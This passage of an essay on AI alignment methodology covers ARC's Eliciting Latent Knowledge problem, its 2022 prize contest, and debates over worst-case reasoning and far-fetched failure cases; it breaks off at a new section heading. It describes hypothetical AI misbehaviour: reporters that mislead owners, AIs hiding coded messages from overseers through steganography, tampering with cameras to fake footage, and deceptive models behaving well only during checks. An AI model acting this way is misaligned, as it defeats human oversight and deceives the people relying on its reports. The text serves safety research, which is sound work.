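The breaker then imagines a careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When he tampers with the camera, it is already clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established *either* that the diamond will be safe *or* that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours a reporter that misleads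 the owner when a theft goes undetected.

The breaker has a similar reply to two more penalties. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with many different predictors, and the builder can penalise reporters that do. But a bad reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like and give nonsense answers when attached to any other. The builder can also compare answers across cases. If two situations are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people can see it, the builder has reason to suspect it. A bad reporter might learn to pass these checks too, although Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument for this is "very far from watertight".

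None of the penalties held up as a complete solution. But Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the hard part was finding any loss that favored the direct translator. By the end, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or many technical ones.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the procedure to the public in early 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published. An entry could win without solving ELK if the breaker had to specify something new about the test case to break it.

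ARC listed nine features of a hard test case. For instance, the predictor may be arbitrarily large, and there may be no later action that would reveal the tampering. An entry had to work when all nine features were present, or include an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent. Later entries also had to handle any new counterexample ARC posted in the comments.

The contest was a red-teaming exercise, meaning an organised attempt to find flaws. Outsiders did most of the building and ARC did most of the breaking, although entrants could also win money for a new counterexample. This reversed the usual roles, in which outsiders attack something the organisers have built.

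The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people and awards of $70,000 for the first round. Holden Karnofsky's entries would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. ARC's *ELK prize results* gave final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize. The largest prize was $20,000, so nobody received the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a promising idea it had not considered.

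### A reporter that helps another AI

The largest family of winning entries grew out of a simpler idea. A thief who takes the diamond can hack the camera so that the footage is the same as if the diamond were safe. A human simulator then gives the same answers in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.

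A reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would choose a world more or less at random from those that fit the footage, and describe that one. Its answers would vary a great deal without being more truthful.

Entrants tried to fix this by requiring the variation to be useful. They proposed training a second AI to do a task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. The most common task was guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator gives information about that state in a simple form, but a second AI with limited computing power probably couldn't decode answers chosen at random.

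This proposal failed because of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The reporter might answer "yes, it is" to signal one thing and "it is still there" to signal another. When people didn't know the answer to a question, it could also give any reply it liked and attach a secret meaning to each one. The two AIs could agree on such a code with very little computation. ARC thought that hidden channels like these were practically always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed in this way.

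Some builders repaired the idea by preventing the reporter from hiding a code in its wording, for example by asking only questions with few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. Both changes should make a secret code much harder to compute.

The breaker then needed a reporter that could hide its message in its choice among consistent accounts of the world. If the reporter is free to describe the far side of the moon, for example, nothing in the vault's footage will contradict it. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but once people suspect that someone has hacked the camera, the footage no longer settles what is in the room, and the reporter can choose among many believable accounts. It may even use its answer to "did anyone tamper with the camera?" to encode part of the message.

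The breaker also had to assume that the reporter could find a suitable world with little computation, which is far from obvious. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that required it of the breaker. No one had shown that these proposals worked, but the breaker now needed more pessimistic assumptions to break them.

### A reporter that changes its answers gradually

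Another family relied on continuity. Suppose a thief repeatedly steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames of the camera's video, so nobody can see it.

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same in reality, so a direct translator describes them in nearly the same way. A human simulator reports the theft nine times and then switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. ARC credits Sam Marks with a proposal to require continuity, under which developers would penalise a reporter when a small change in the world produced a large change in its answers.

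Applying the penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed. The obvious method, comparing the predictor's internal states, can fail because the predictor might describe the world in sentences, and inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but completely changes its meaning. With a predictor like this, an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly between similar internal states, and a human simulator's answers could easily look smoother.

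The builder can reply by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, perhaps so that its predictions change gradually as its internal state changes. ARC doubted that such a representation always exists. A more direct objection is that the world itself can change abruptly. A tiny change in a ball's momentum may determine whether it clears an obstacle, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. Penalizing sudden changes would then penalize an honest reporter too. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided this problem and still favoured the direct translator.

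### How ARC judged the entries

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grouped about 90% of the 197 proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC's researchers had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The search therefore covered far fewer than 197 separate ideas. Anyone who cites the size of a search as evidence should also say how many different approaches it included.

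ARC also said that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes, which it did not have time to correct. Judging was difficult partly because an entry deserved a prize if it required a new counterexample, and the judges could not always say what counted as new. Several entrants proposed limiting which parts of the predictor a reporter could read. The judges said that the counterexamples to some of these proposals had the same structure as the counterexample to ARC's own penalty on waiting for the footage, but were not technically the same.

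That level of inconsistency does little harm in a contest with modest prizes, but a developer who had been refused permission to deploy a system could fairly demand more consistent judgments. At the least, reviewers would need to decide in advance when two counterexamples count as the same, and have a second group judge a sample of the cases.

ARC also objected that some entries were uncompetitive. Several people suggested training in simulated worlds, where the developers would know the truth about everything. ARC replied that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, so a predictor trained only in them would probably do worse than its rivals. If developers added training on the real world, the reporter might be honest in the simulations but not outside them.

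### Why ARC chose this method, and what followed

Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. They can also work with simple imagined AIs, since a strategy meant to work in every case has to work in those. And they don't have to predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

They also worried about running out of time. A method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people may work well until shortly before it fails, leaving little time to develop another. Existing models were too weak to show some of the problems that concerned them, so waiting for experiments could have meant starting too late.

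Many machine learning researchers had told ARC that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback to make progress. ARC shared this concern and offered the game as a partial answer. The players learn within hours or days whether an idea survives, and they count it as a failure if they can't make an idea precise. This gives quick feedback about the argument, but not about whether the imagined cases resemble real training. Christiano gave a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted researchers to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

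In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or would at least understand what made it so difficult. Christiano himself was more cautious. He put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of making enough progress within a year to change their whole picture of the problem at 25%.

No solution to ELK followed, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a different approach, in which it tries to find the reason for particular correlations in a model's output. In a later ARC post, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. ARC also recommended a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former member, on the obstacles its programme faces. In 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* still described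 ELK as unresolved.

The contest helped people learn the method. One entrant later wrote that seeing the game played was the most valuable part of ELK for them. But they found it strange to discard a proposal because of a single counterexample, and would rather have ranked proposals by how much each one raised the chance of getting an honest reporter, even if only by 2%. They also remembered people asking what would remain to be solved if ARC succeeded. A builder who wins a round has dealt with one part of a plan, and someone still has to explain how that part fits with the rest.

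### Playing for probabilities

The game can accommodate the entrant's request for probabilities. Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, points out that the builder can argue for a weaker conclusion, such as "this will probably work". The breaker still looks for counterexamples. If the builder thinks a counterexample is unlikely, they have to state the assumption behind that judgment so that others can examine it.

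An unlikely counterexample can still be serious if it suggests many more of the same kind. Suppose a breaker describes a failure that has a 2% chance of happening and could easily describe 29 others, all independent and equally likely. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 45%. A builder who dismissed each one as unlikely would badly underestimate the overall risk.

Demski prefers to treat the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan while the builder guards against rejecting a good one. A good breaker therefore looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. It is encouraging if only small technical objections remain, because this suggests that the general plan is plausible enough to need working out in detail.

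Demski also warns against treating a breaker's statements as predictions. Researchers often discuss "wireheading", in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. According to him, they mean only that rewards alone can't rule this out, though an outsider might think they are sure it will happen. If somebody proposed a safety plan that depended on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the AI *doesn't* wirehead.

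A critic replied under the post that the game leads people to keep assuming speculative dangers are real, until they are searching only a "tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. The critic gave the example of rewarding an AI for approaching a diamond, and argued that whether it comes to care about diamonds or the reward depends on details of training that researchers can investigate now. The critic said players tend to conclude that the simple method won't work, when they should ask under what conditions it would.

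Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument. He suspected that the problem was how people play, since they treat a counterexample as final and forget to return to ideas they have rejected. In the discussion that followed, he added that the builder can run an experiment next, though he doubted that we could learn much about far more capable systems from results on current ones. The critic accepted that the complaint was about the usual practice and not the ideal version.

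ARC's rules encourage the habit the critic describes, because a builder who can't rule out the breaker's case has to find a new strategy, even if an experiment could have settled the matter. A reviewer can reduce the damage by noting which assumption would have saved each rejected proposal. If later evidence supports the assumption, the reviewer can reconsider the proposal.

### Advice for both players

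ARC's guidance to entrants applies to most alignment proposals. A builder who offers no counterexample to their own proposal should describe it precisely enough that a reader knows how to implement it "without wondering if that's really what you meant". A broad idea is acceptable if it comes with one specific version that readers can examine, or with a counterexample that defeats the whole category, which saves others from exploring it.

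Someone who proposes a penalty should work through at least one concrete case that has all the difficult features, and confirm that the penalty favors the honest reporter in that case. The Alignment Research Center also warned that better data alone was unlikely to be enough. It expected a successful loss function to depend on how the model works internally as well as on its answers.

The breaker's most general strategy is to assume that the model learns exactly what the loss rewards, and then describe that behavior. For example, a loss that penalizes disagreement with human labels rewards the model for simulating the person who wrote them. If developers reward answers that vary, the model can vary them at random, and if they reward answers that help another AI, it can send that AI a coded message. The breaker can find all of these failures by reading the loss carefully, without a theory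 of how the model thinks.

The builder can reply by explaining why training would not find the behaviour the breaker describes, for instance because regularisation penalises it more than honesty, or by showing that the method stays safe even if the model deliberately works out how to get the lowest possible loss. Replying that the model "probably wouldn't think of that" is not enough under ARC's rules, but it could be under a typical-case standard if the builder can say why the behaviour is unlikely and how an experiment might prove them wrong.

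## Deciding whether a far-fetched failure case counts

Under ARC's rules, a breaker can win with a case that will probably never happen, such as a predictor that reasons with one tidy Bayes net. A builder who only says "that's far-fetched" loses the round. In other settings that can be a good answer, depending mostly on what would cause the failure. People who argue over strange counterexamples often have different causes in mind.

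### Christiano's test of plausibility

In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts a failure story as plausible if he sees no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the real world. He says in the comments that this is a low bar, since he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He can therefore count a story as plausible without predicting that it will happen. For example, he thinks an AI hacking its cameras to please human raters is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and says it might take a long time.

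The story still has to make sense once someone fills in the details. For the hacked cameras, Christiano suggests explaining how the AI fools people. Perhaps it changes some configuration files, creating a security hole nobody understands, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He would also explain what the AI gains by tampering. Perhaps the developers want it to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to judge the design. Each detail makes the story less probable, because more things have to be true at once, but the purpose of adding details is that they can expose a hidden contradiction.

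His story about an AI that simulates atoms contained a contradiction. He meant it as a counterexample to imitative generalisation, which judges each change to people's model of the world by its prior probability (how plausible it looks in advance) and by how well people then predict the video. The imagined AI reads the video data directly from the simulated computer that stores it. To predict equally well, people would need all the same facts about atoms. Adding a statement about which atoms make up the diamond would make their model more complicated without improving their predictions.

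If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, adding a 100-bit statement about the diamond would make the model about 10³⁰ times less probable without improving its predictions. The search would therefore discard the information people need to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

Such a simulation would have to include the computer it runs on, which is impossible. Christiano therefore replaced it with a model that was only more detailed than human concepts or, more realistically, one that was simpler but alien. Nothing in the search would favor keeping a translation into human terms in these cases either. He decided this version could probably happen and went back to improving the method.

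The failure didn't depend on the atoms. It required only a model that predicts well without using human concepts, and the contradiction didn't rule out such a model. A builder who finds a mistake in a breaker's story should therefore check whether the failure depends on that mistake before claiming to have won the round.

When a failure story conflicts with an assumption that researchers are willing to rely on, Christiano adds the assumption to his list and discards every story that violates it. He also discards stories in which the model is too weak to speak or to understand roughly what people want. Stating an assumption is more useful than calling a story unrealistic, because other people can then challenge the assumption.

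Many people object that real neural networks do not learn anything as tidy as a physics simulation or a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and that it would be odd for a good reporter to fail only when the predictor was tidy. Christiano adds that he knows of no alignment method that works *because* the model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have a desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. If somebody proposed a method that relied on complexity, the simple cases would be an unfair test of it, and the builder should be allowed to say so.

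The test also depends on judgment. Computer scientists who study worst cases can specify an example exactly, such as a network of two dense clusters with only two links between them, but nobody can specify a whole world that way. Christiano thinks this difference is usually one of degree, and points out that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually developed precise definitions. But he concedes that computer scientists have firmer grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case.

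### Six reasons to assume the worst

A plausible failure may still be too unlikely to matter. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes six reasons for assuming the worst anyway. He thinks people often confuse them, although each calls for a different reply to the objection that a failure is far-fetched.

**Something is optimising against you.** Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a trap they miss. Shlegeris would agree that such a plan is strange compared with plans in general, but he would still expect it, because a powerful process is selecting plans like it. To change his mind, someone who finds the case too far-fetched would have to show that no such selection is happening, or that harmful plans don't exist or are too hard to find.

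Some researchers argue that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a reliably aligned one. On this view, deception isn't a far-fetched case, and the two sides should argue about the actual proportions of deceptive and aligned models. If half the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting one would be 50%.

A far-fetched failure case counts if you want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Alignment researchers sometimes design training methods as if they had no tools for seeing inside a model, even though they expect to have some. They can admit that the case is surprisingly bad and still want to solve it, unless someone has shown that their assumptions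 make the problem impossible. A proposal that fails under such assumptions isn't a general solution, but it might work well under the conditions developers plan for.

Researchers may want to work on the situations where effort matters most. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. If *p* is the current chance of success, a small amount of progress raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The same work is therefore worth about 25 times as much at 50%, assuming the situations are equally likely to arise. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should concentrate on situations worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is almost certain should concentrate on better ones. This can help a researcher choose a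 project, but it is not a reason for a reviewer to reject a proposal.

**Many small risks add up.** A terrorist might join the people labelling the training data and poison it. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but he suspects there are about a hundred other scenarios that are just as plausible. If each of a hundred independent risks has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is

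1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%. That is about 95 times the 0.1% limit for the high-stakes deployment discussed earlier, even though no single risk exceeds the limit. If all hundred had the same cause and always happened together, the total would be only 0.1%. Any particular far-fetched failure probably won't happen, but somebody should still try to prevent the whole group. Fixing one failure lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so each fix has to take little effort or deal with several risks at once.

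**People are too optimistic.** Ryan Greenblatt suggested adding the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go better than similar plans usually do. Shlegeris gives no reply to this argument. The planning fallacy is a reason to be less confident in every proposal, but not a reason to think a particular counterexample deserves attention.

Mary Phuong proposed reducing the list to two questions: when should people *believe* that things will go badly, and when should they *focus* on cases where things go badly? An active adversary or a mostly bad set of possibilities is a reason to believe it. Wanting a general solution is only a reason to focus on the bad cases. ARC mainly gives reasons to focus, such as being able to work quickly with simple cases, so when it rejects a strategy, it isn't predicting that the strategy would fail in practice.

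### Random draws and searches

Suppose one option in a million is harmful. If someone picks an option at random, the chance of harm is 0.0001%. Now suppose an AI examines ten million independent options and takes a harmful one if it finds any. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

When only a tiny fraction of possible actions are dangerous, a random draw is unlikely to pick one, but a search over the same actions still might.

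A breaker needs to show both that harmful options exist and that whatever the system is selecting for tends to favour them. If the search ranks the ten million options by something unrelated to harm, its top choice is still harmful only 0.0001% of the time. If each harmful option is a thousand times as likely as any harmless one to come out on top, the chance is about 0.1%.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky's dialogue between a philanthropist and a security expert named Coral, gives a more extreme example from computer security. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a computer could try a billion random inputs every second until the end of the universe and never hit one. But someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Coral says the attacker's hostility matters less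 than the fact that something is steering the program towards unusual states.

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that any kind of optimisation has this effect, even when nobody is hostile. A number drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 will be above 4 only about 0.003% of the time (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4). But the largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to be above 4, because about 32 of them will be.

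Strong optimisation can also turn a small error in the target into a large error in the result. For example, an optimiser might be given random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have to choose the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, its choice could be near either end, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, its choice will almost certainly be very close to 1, and the same change will move it very close to 0. A slightly wrong measure of success could therefore be harmless in a weak AI but determine everything a stronger one does.

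The SmartVault contains both a search and a training process, and how to judge an objection depends on which one it concerns. Plans that fake the footage may be extremely rare, but the AI's search favours them because a fake scene can look better to the raters than anything the AI could really achieve. The builder therefore has to argue that no such plan exists or that the AI can't find one, not just that such plans are rare.

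Stopping some of the tricks a misaligned AI could use achieves little, because it can use another. But if a few of the models that training could produce would be dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are, since a model that nobody ever trains can't do anything. Shlegeris says he confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote his post. The reporter in ARC's baseline is an example of the second, because it comes from gradient descent, which doesn't optimize for dishonesty. By this reasoning, the human simulator is a serious objection only if training is reasonably likely to produce it.

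Training selects models with low loss, so it isn't a random draw either. Labelling errors, for instance, favour the human simulator even when nothing hostile is involved. A builder who says that gradient descent has no bad intentions therefore still has to explain what it rewards. And if training does produce a misaligned model, that model might start acting against its developers before training ends.

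### Why security thinking might apply

Yudkowsky's main lesson from computer security is that designers should remove doubtful assumptions so they don't have to argue about them. MIRI's dialogue illustrates this with passwords. A careful programmer might encrypt the password file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral, a character in the dialogue, asks why they don't hide seven keys. The extra keys would add little, because an attacker who can reach the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

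A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The computer can scramble whatever a user types and compare the results. An attacker who steals the file gets nothing the computer would accept as a password, so the programmer no longer needs to assume that the file is secret. The dialogue calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", and says that security mindset also requires defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. (The commenter who proposed the ladder of five standards used the same two names for levels of proof.)

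A builder can also answer a strange objection without deciding how likely it is. Somebody told Yudkowsky that an AI was unlikely to improve itself dramatically overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, after a certain amount, stop and wait for a person to check it. If this works, the designer doesn't need to know how fast an AI can improve.

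The habit also involves taking oddities seriously even when they seem harmless. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out everything that might be sent there, but not using someone else's domain would have been easier and safer.

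*Security Mindset* quotes another example from the security writer Bruce Schneier. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier linked to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The product relies on people painting only their own belongings.

Yudkowsky's rule for AI is that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. The SmartVault breaks this rule because its AI searches for footage that people like and may find a way to fake it. Adding cameras only makes such a way harder to find, which is close to ARC's reason for not depending on cameras.

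But some assumptions have no substitute as convenient as a hash. ARC did not want to assume that training would happen to find the honest reporter, so it tried one strategy after another, but it never found a design that removed the assumption. Coral also concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. A reviewer can fairly insist on an easy redesign, but pointing out an assumption doesn't show that a better design exists.

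Garrabrant wants people to understand AI the way engineers understand steam engines or rockets. He doesn't ask for certainty, which he calls "an impossibly high standard". To show when evidence is enough without a proof, he uses the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s in bases 2 through 5. Nobody knows whether any number above 1 does this in bases 2 through 6, but people have checked numbers up to 2,000 digits long without finding one, and simple probability suggests that none exists. Garrabrant would rather bet the world that there is no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

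He would also be satisfied with strong evidence about an asteroid or a plague, but not about AI, because AI optimises. A reader objected that even a superintelligence could not find a number that doesn't exist. The reader is right, and a builder can defend a system the same way, by showing that it has no harmful options. But the builder can't assume that harmful options are scattered at random and then rely on the AI not to find them.

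### When the strange case is the expected one

Some disagreements about what will probably happen look like disagreements about caution. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares expects an AI to make a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly begin to work across many new areas while its alignment does not keep up. Many people would regard this as a remote possibility, but Soares thinks it is the problem that a proposal has to solve.

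Soares applies this to ELK and raises three difficulties. First, the AI may gain its new abilities from something other than gradient descent, much as people gained modern technology through culture rather than genetic change. Developers might then be unable to correct its behaviour through training. Second, the AI may develop concepts the reporter can't interpret. Soares compares this to scanning our ancestors' brains as they evolved. A researcher might understand the visual system very well, but find the tools that worked there of little use once our ancestors began to think about abstract mathematics. Third, if the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, developers must also ensure that it stays honest.

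Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away. He warns that he may be misrepresenting the people whose plans he discusses, and his account of ELK is based on an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt. But he makes a good point about people who say the sharp left turn won't happen. They can legitimately dispute that the problem exists, but that doesn't show their plan would work if the turn did happen.

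A builder could reply that Soares hasn't described a case precisely enough to count under ARC's rules. He doesn't say how the new abilities would arise in a particular predictor or which dishonest reporter would result, so it's hard to improve the proposal in response. His objection is most useful for questioning the assumption that most of an AI's abilities will come from the kind of training that its reporter can follow. If that assumption holds, much of his criticism of ELK no longer applies. If it doesn't, a reporter that passed every earlier test might stop working just when people needed it.

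### Why the security analogy might mislead

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that intuitions from computer security don't transfer well to machine learning, because many changes that would ruin a secure system do little damage to a neural network. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer (the usual design for a language model) with little loss of performance. They can also combine skills by adding together the weight changes from different kinds of training. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or create a serious weakness.

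Pope's more important argument is that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to defeat a technique that works. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers find ways around it. An alignment technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time should work just as well next time, so Pope considers it very close to a complete solution.

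A stable success rate is valuable because developers can measure it and try to improve it. Whether a 99% success rate is enough depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If the limit on failures for a deployment is 0.1%, a technique that fails 1% of the time exceeds it tenfold.

Developers would also need to tell the failures from the successes. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well during checks in order to be deployed, and developers might wrongly count it among the 99%. In this example, there was no adversary during training but the training produced one, which is why Shlegeris can agree with Pope about gradient descent and with Yudkowsky about a misaligned AI.

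Pope accepts that adversarial users work hard to find prompts that make ChatGPT break its rules, and that they often succeed. He points out that ChatGPT doesn't itself steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost any person act badly too, but we don't conclude that everyone is immoral, because decent people try to avoid such situations. An AI with decent values might likewise try to protect itself from manipulation.

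This is a good answer to a breaker who only shows that some bad input exists. It doesn't help much when people are looking for that input and the damage would be severe, because an AI that wants to avoid manipulation may still be manipulated by a skilled attacker. A reviewer has to ask who chooses the inputs and what they could gain from a failure.

Companies tolerate some weaknesses even when they have real adversaries. In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former consultant describes how large firms deal with fraud. They lose some money to it every year and take precautions, but much less elaborate ones than their security experts want. A hundredfold increase in fraud would put them out of business, but they think that's unlikely. This approach is reasonable if losses stay small enough to absorb and a firm would notice them growing in time to respond, but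 it would be a poor model for a failure that nobody could reverse.

Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), objects to the design that makes many of these counterexamples possible. Suppose developers build an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person *thinks* a plan will produce. The agent has a reason to look for plans that the person overrates, so the developers need a grader that never overrates a plan. Turner considers this extremely hard, unnatural and unnecessary. He thinks there are believable accounts of training in which an AI comes to care about the right thing without a grader that is correct about every conceivable plan.

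If he is right, a strange plan that fools the SmartVault's raters is strong evidence against searching for highly rated plans, but weak evidence against alignment methods that don't rely on that search. Someone might still build the unsafe design, as ARC worries.

Turner and Yudkowsky both think this design is a mistake, because it sets an AI searching for something that would hurt its developers and then relies on the developers to block every route. They disagree about how hard it is to build something better. A breaker who attacks one of Turner's alternatives needs to find a failure in that alternative and can't just reuse the camera example.

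### Evidence and double standards

The dispute has continued as AI systems have become more capable. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that we should expect disaster. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they had expected evidence but found vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

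Their complaint is strongest when someone uses a failure story to predict what will happen, because a reviewer shouldn't assign disaster a high probability on the basis of a story that no experiment could count against. It is weaker when a breaker uses the story only to show a gap in an argument for safety. For example, the human simulator shows that correct answers on easy questions don't guarantee an honest reporter, which would be true even if nobody had ever trained a human simulator.

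Pessimists can reply that an argument about extremely capable systems may predict very little about weaker ones, so the good behaviour of existing models doesn't refute it. This is logically correct, but it also means that bad behaviour in existing models isn't strong evidence for the argument, unless someone explains why good and bad behaviour should be treated differently. A breaker should be able to say in advance which results would make the failure seem less likely.

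A custom in computer security supports the critics here. Many security teams expect anyone who reports a weakness to supply a proof of concept, a demonstration that it can be exploited, so that experts don't spend all their time on imaginary problems. But a security team can safely run the demonstration on a test machine, while nobody can demonstrate a failure that requires a system more capable than any in existence. A breaker can still often demonstrate part of the failure, for example by training a small model to answer questions and checking whether it copies its labellers' mistakes.

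A demand for proof can also be unfair because people apply it selectively. Scott Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigour. *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) opens with a joke by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who said that nobody can step into the same river twice. In the joke, if someone tried to take an ox Heraclitus had bought, arguing that it had changed since then and was no longer the animal he paid for, Heraclitus would quickly adopt a looser standard for what counts as the same ox.

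A reviewer makes a mistake by holding a new safety method to a standard that the old one never met. A developer makes the same mistake by asking for experimental proof of every danger while accepting an untested story about why their system will be safe. Both can avoid it by testing the objection against the alternatives as well. If it counts equally against every option, it gives no reason to prefer one, though it might be a reason to build none of them.

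ARC applies its worst-case rule to every strategy, including its own, so the rule isn't an isolated demand for rigor within ARC's research. It could become one if a reviewer applied it only to a proposal they already disliked.

### Questions for sorting objections

A reviewer can put an objection into one of three groups. A fatal objection means that the proposal shouldn't go ahead for the stated use unless someone changes it. A conditional objection depends on an assumption that someone can name and investigate. A negligible objection is incoherent, or so unlikely or harmless that it shouldn't affect the decision. These questions help to place it:

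1. Does the story still make sense when the breaker adds details? If it contains a contradiction, does the failure survive a repair?
2. What would make the failure happen? If an AI's search, a hostile user or the training loss favours it, its rarity among all possibilities is not a defence.
3. If nothing favours it, how common is it among the outcomes that could realistically occur? The reviewer can compare this estimate with the limit for the proposed use.
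4. Which assumption would prevent the failure, and what evidence would show that the assumption is true?
5. Could the developers change the design cheaply so that they no longer need the assumption?
6. How many similar failures could the breaker describe, and do they have a common cause?
7. Would the same objection defeat the method that people would use instead?

The answer to one question can change how much another matters. If the developers can remove an assumption with almost no effort, they should usually do so rather than spend months estimating its probability. A failure that is negligible in a small trial may be fatal if the developers want to run a million copies.

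| Objection | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The SmartVault's AI fakes the footage, and people have only the footage to judge by. | The search favours fakes that look good, so only a showing that the AI can't produce one would help. | Fatal for a capable AI |
| Training on easy questions produces a human simulator. | Does training tend to find the direct translator when both fit the labels? | Conditional, though fatal under ARC's rule |
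| The AI's abilities outgrow the reporter, as Soares expects. | Will most of its new abilities come from training that the reporter can follow? | Conditional |
| The predictor simulates every atom, including those in its own computer. | The story is impossible, but the problem remains with a merely unfamiliar model. | Negligible as first told, conditional after the repair |
| The reporter is honest except in one year, when it answers "banana" to everything. | Nothing in training favours this, and ordinary regularisation discourages it. | Negligible |

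Conditional objections are the easiest to mishandle, because the builder may treat them as harmless and the breaker as decisive. For the human simulator objection, the reviewer should write down the assumption that training prefers the direct translator, and list the models and questions for which anyone has checked it. If nobody can check it for the system the developers want to deploy, the objection rules out that deployment, though the proposal could still go ahead as an experiment.

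## Proposing and refuting: what a search that finds nothing shows

Under ARC's rules, a proposal is ready for testing once the builder has answered every fatal objection and nobody can think of another. People may have run out of objections because the method is sound, but they may also have searched too little or all looked in the same places.

### Three asymmetries

Refuting a proposal differs from making one in logic, in effort and in reward.

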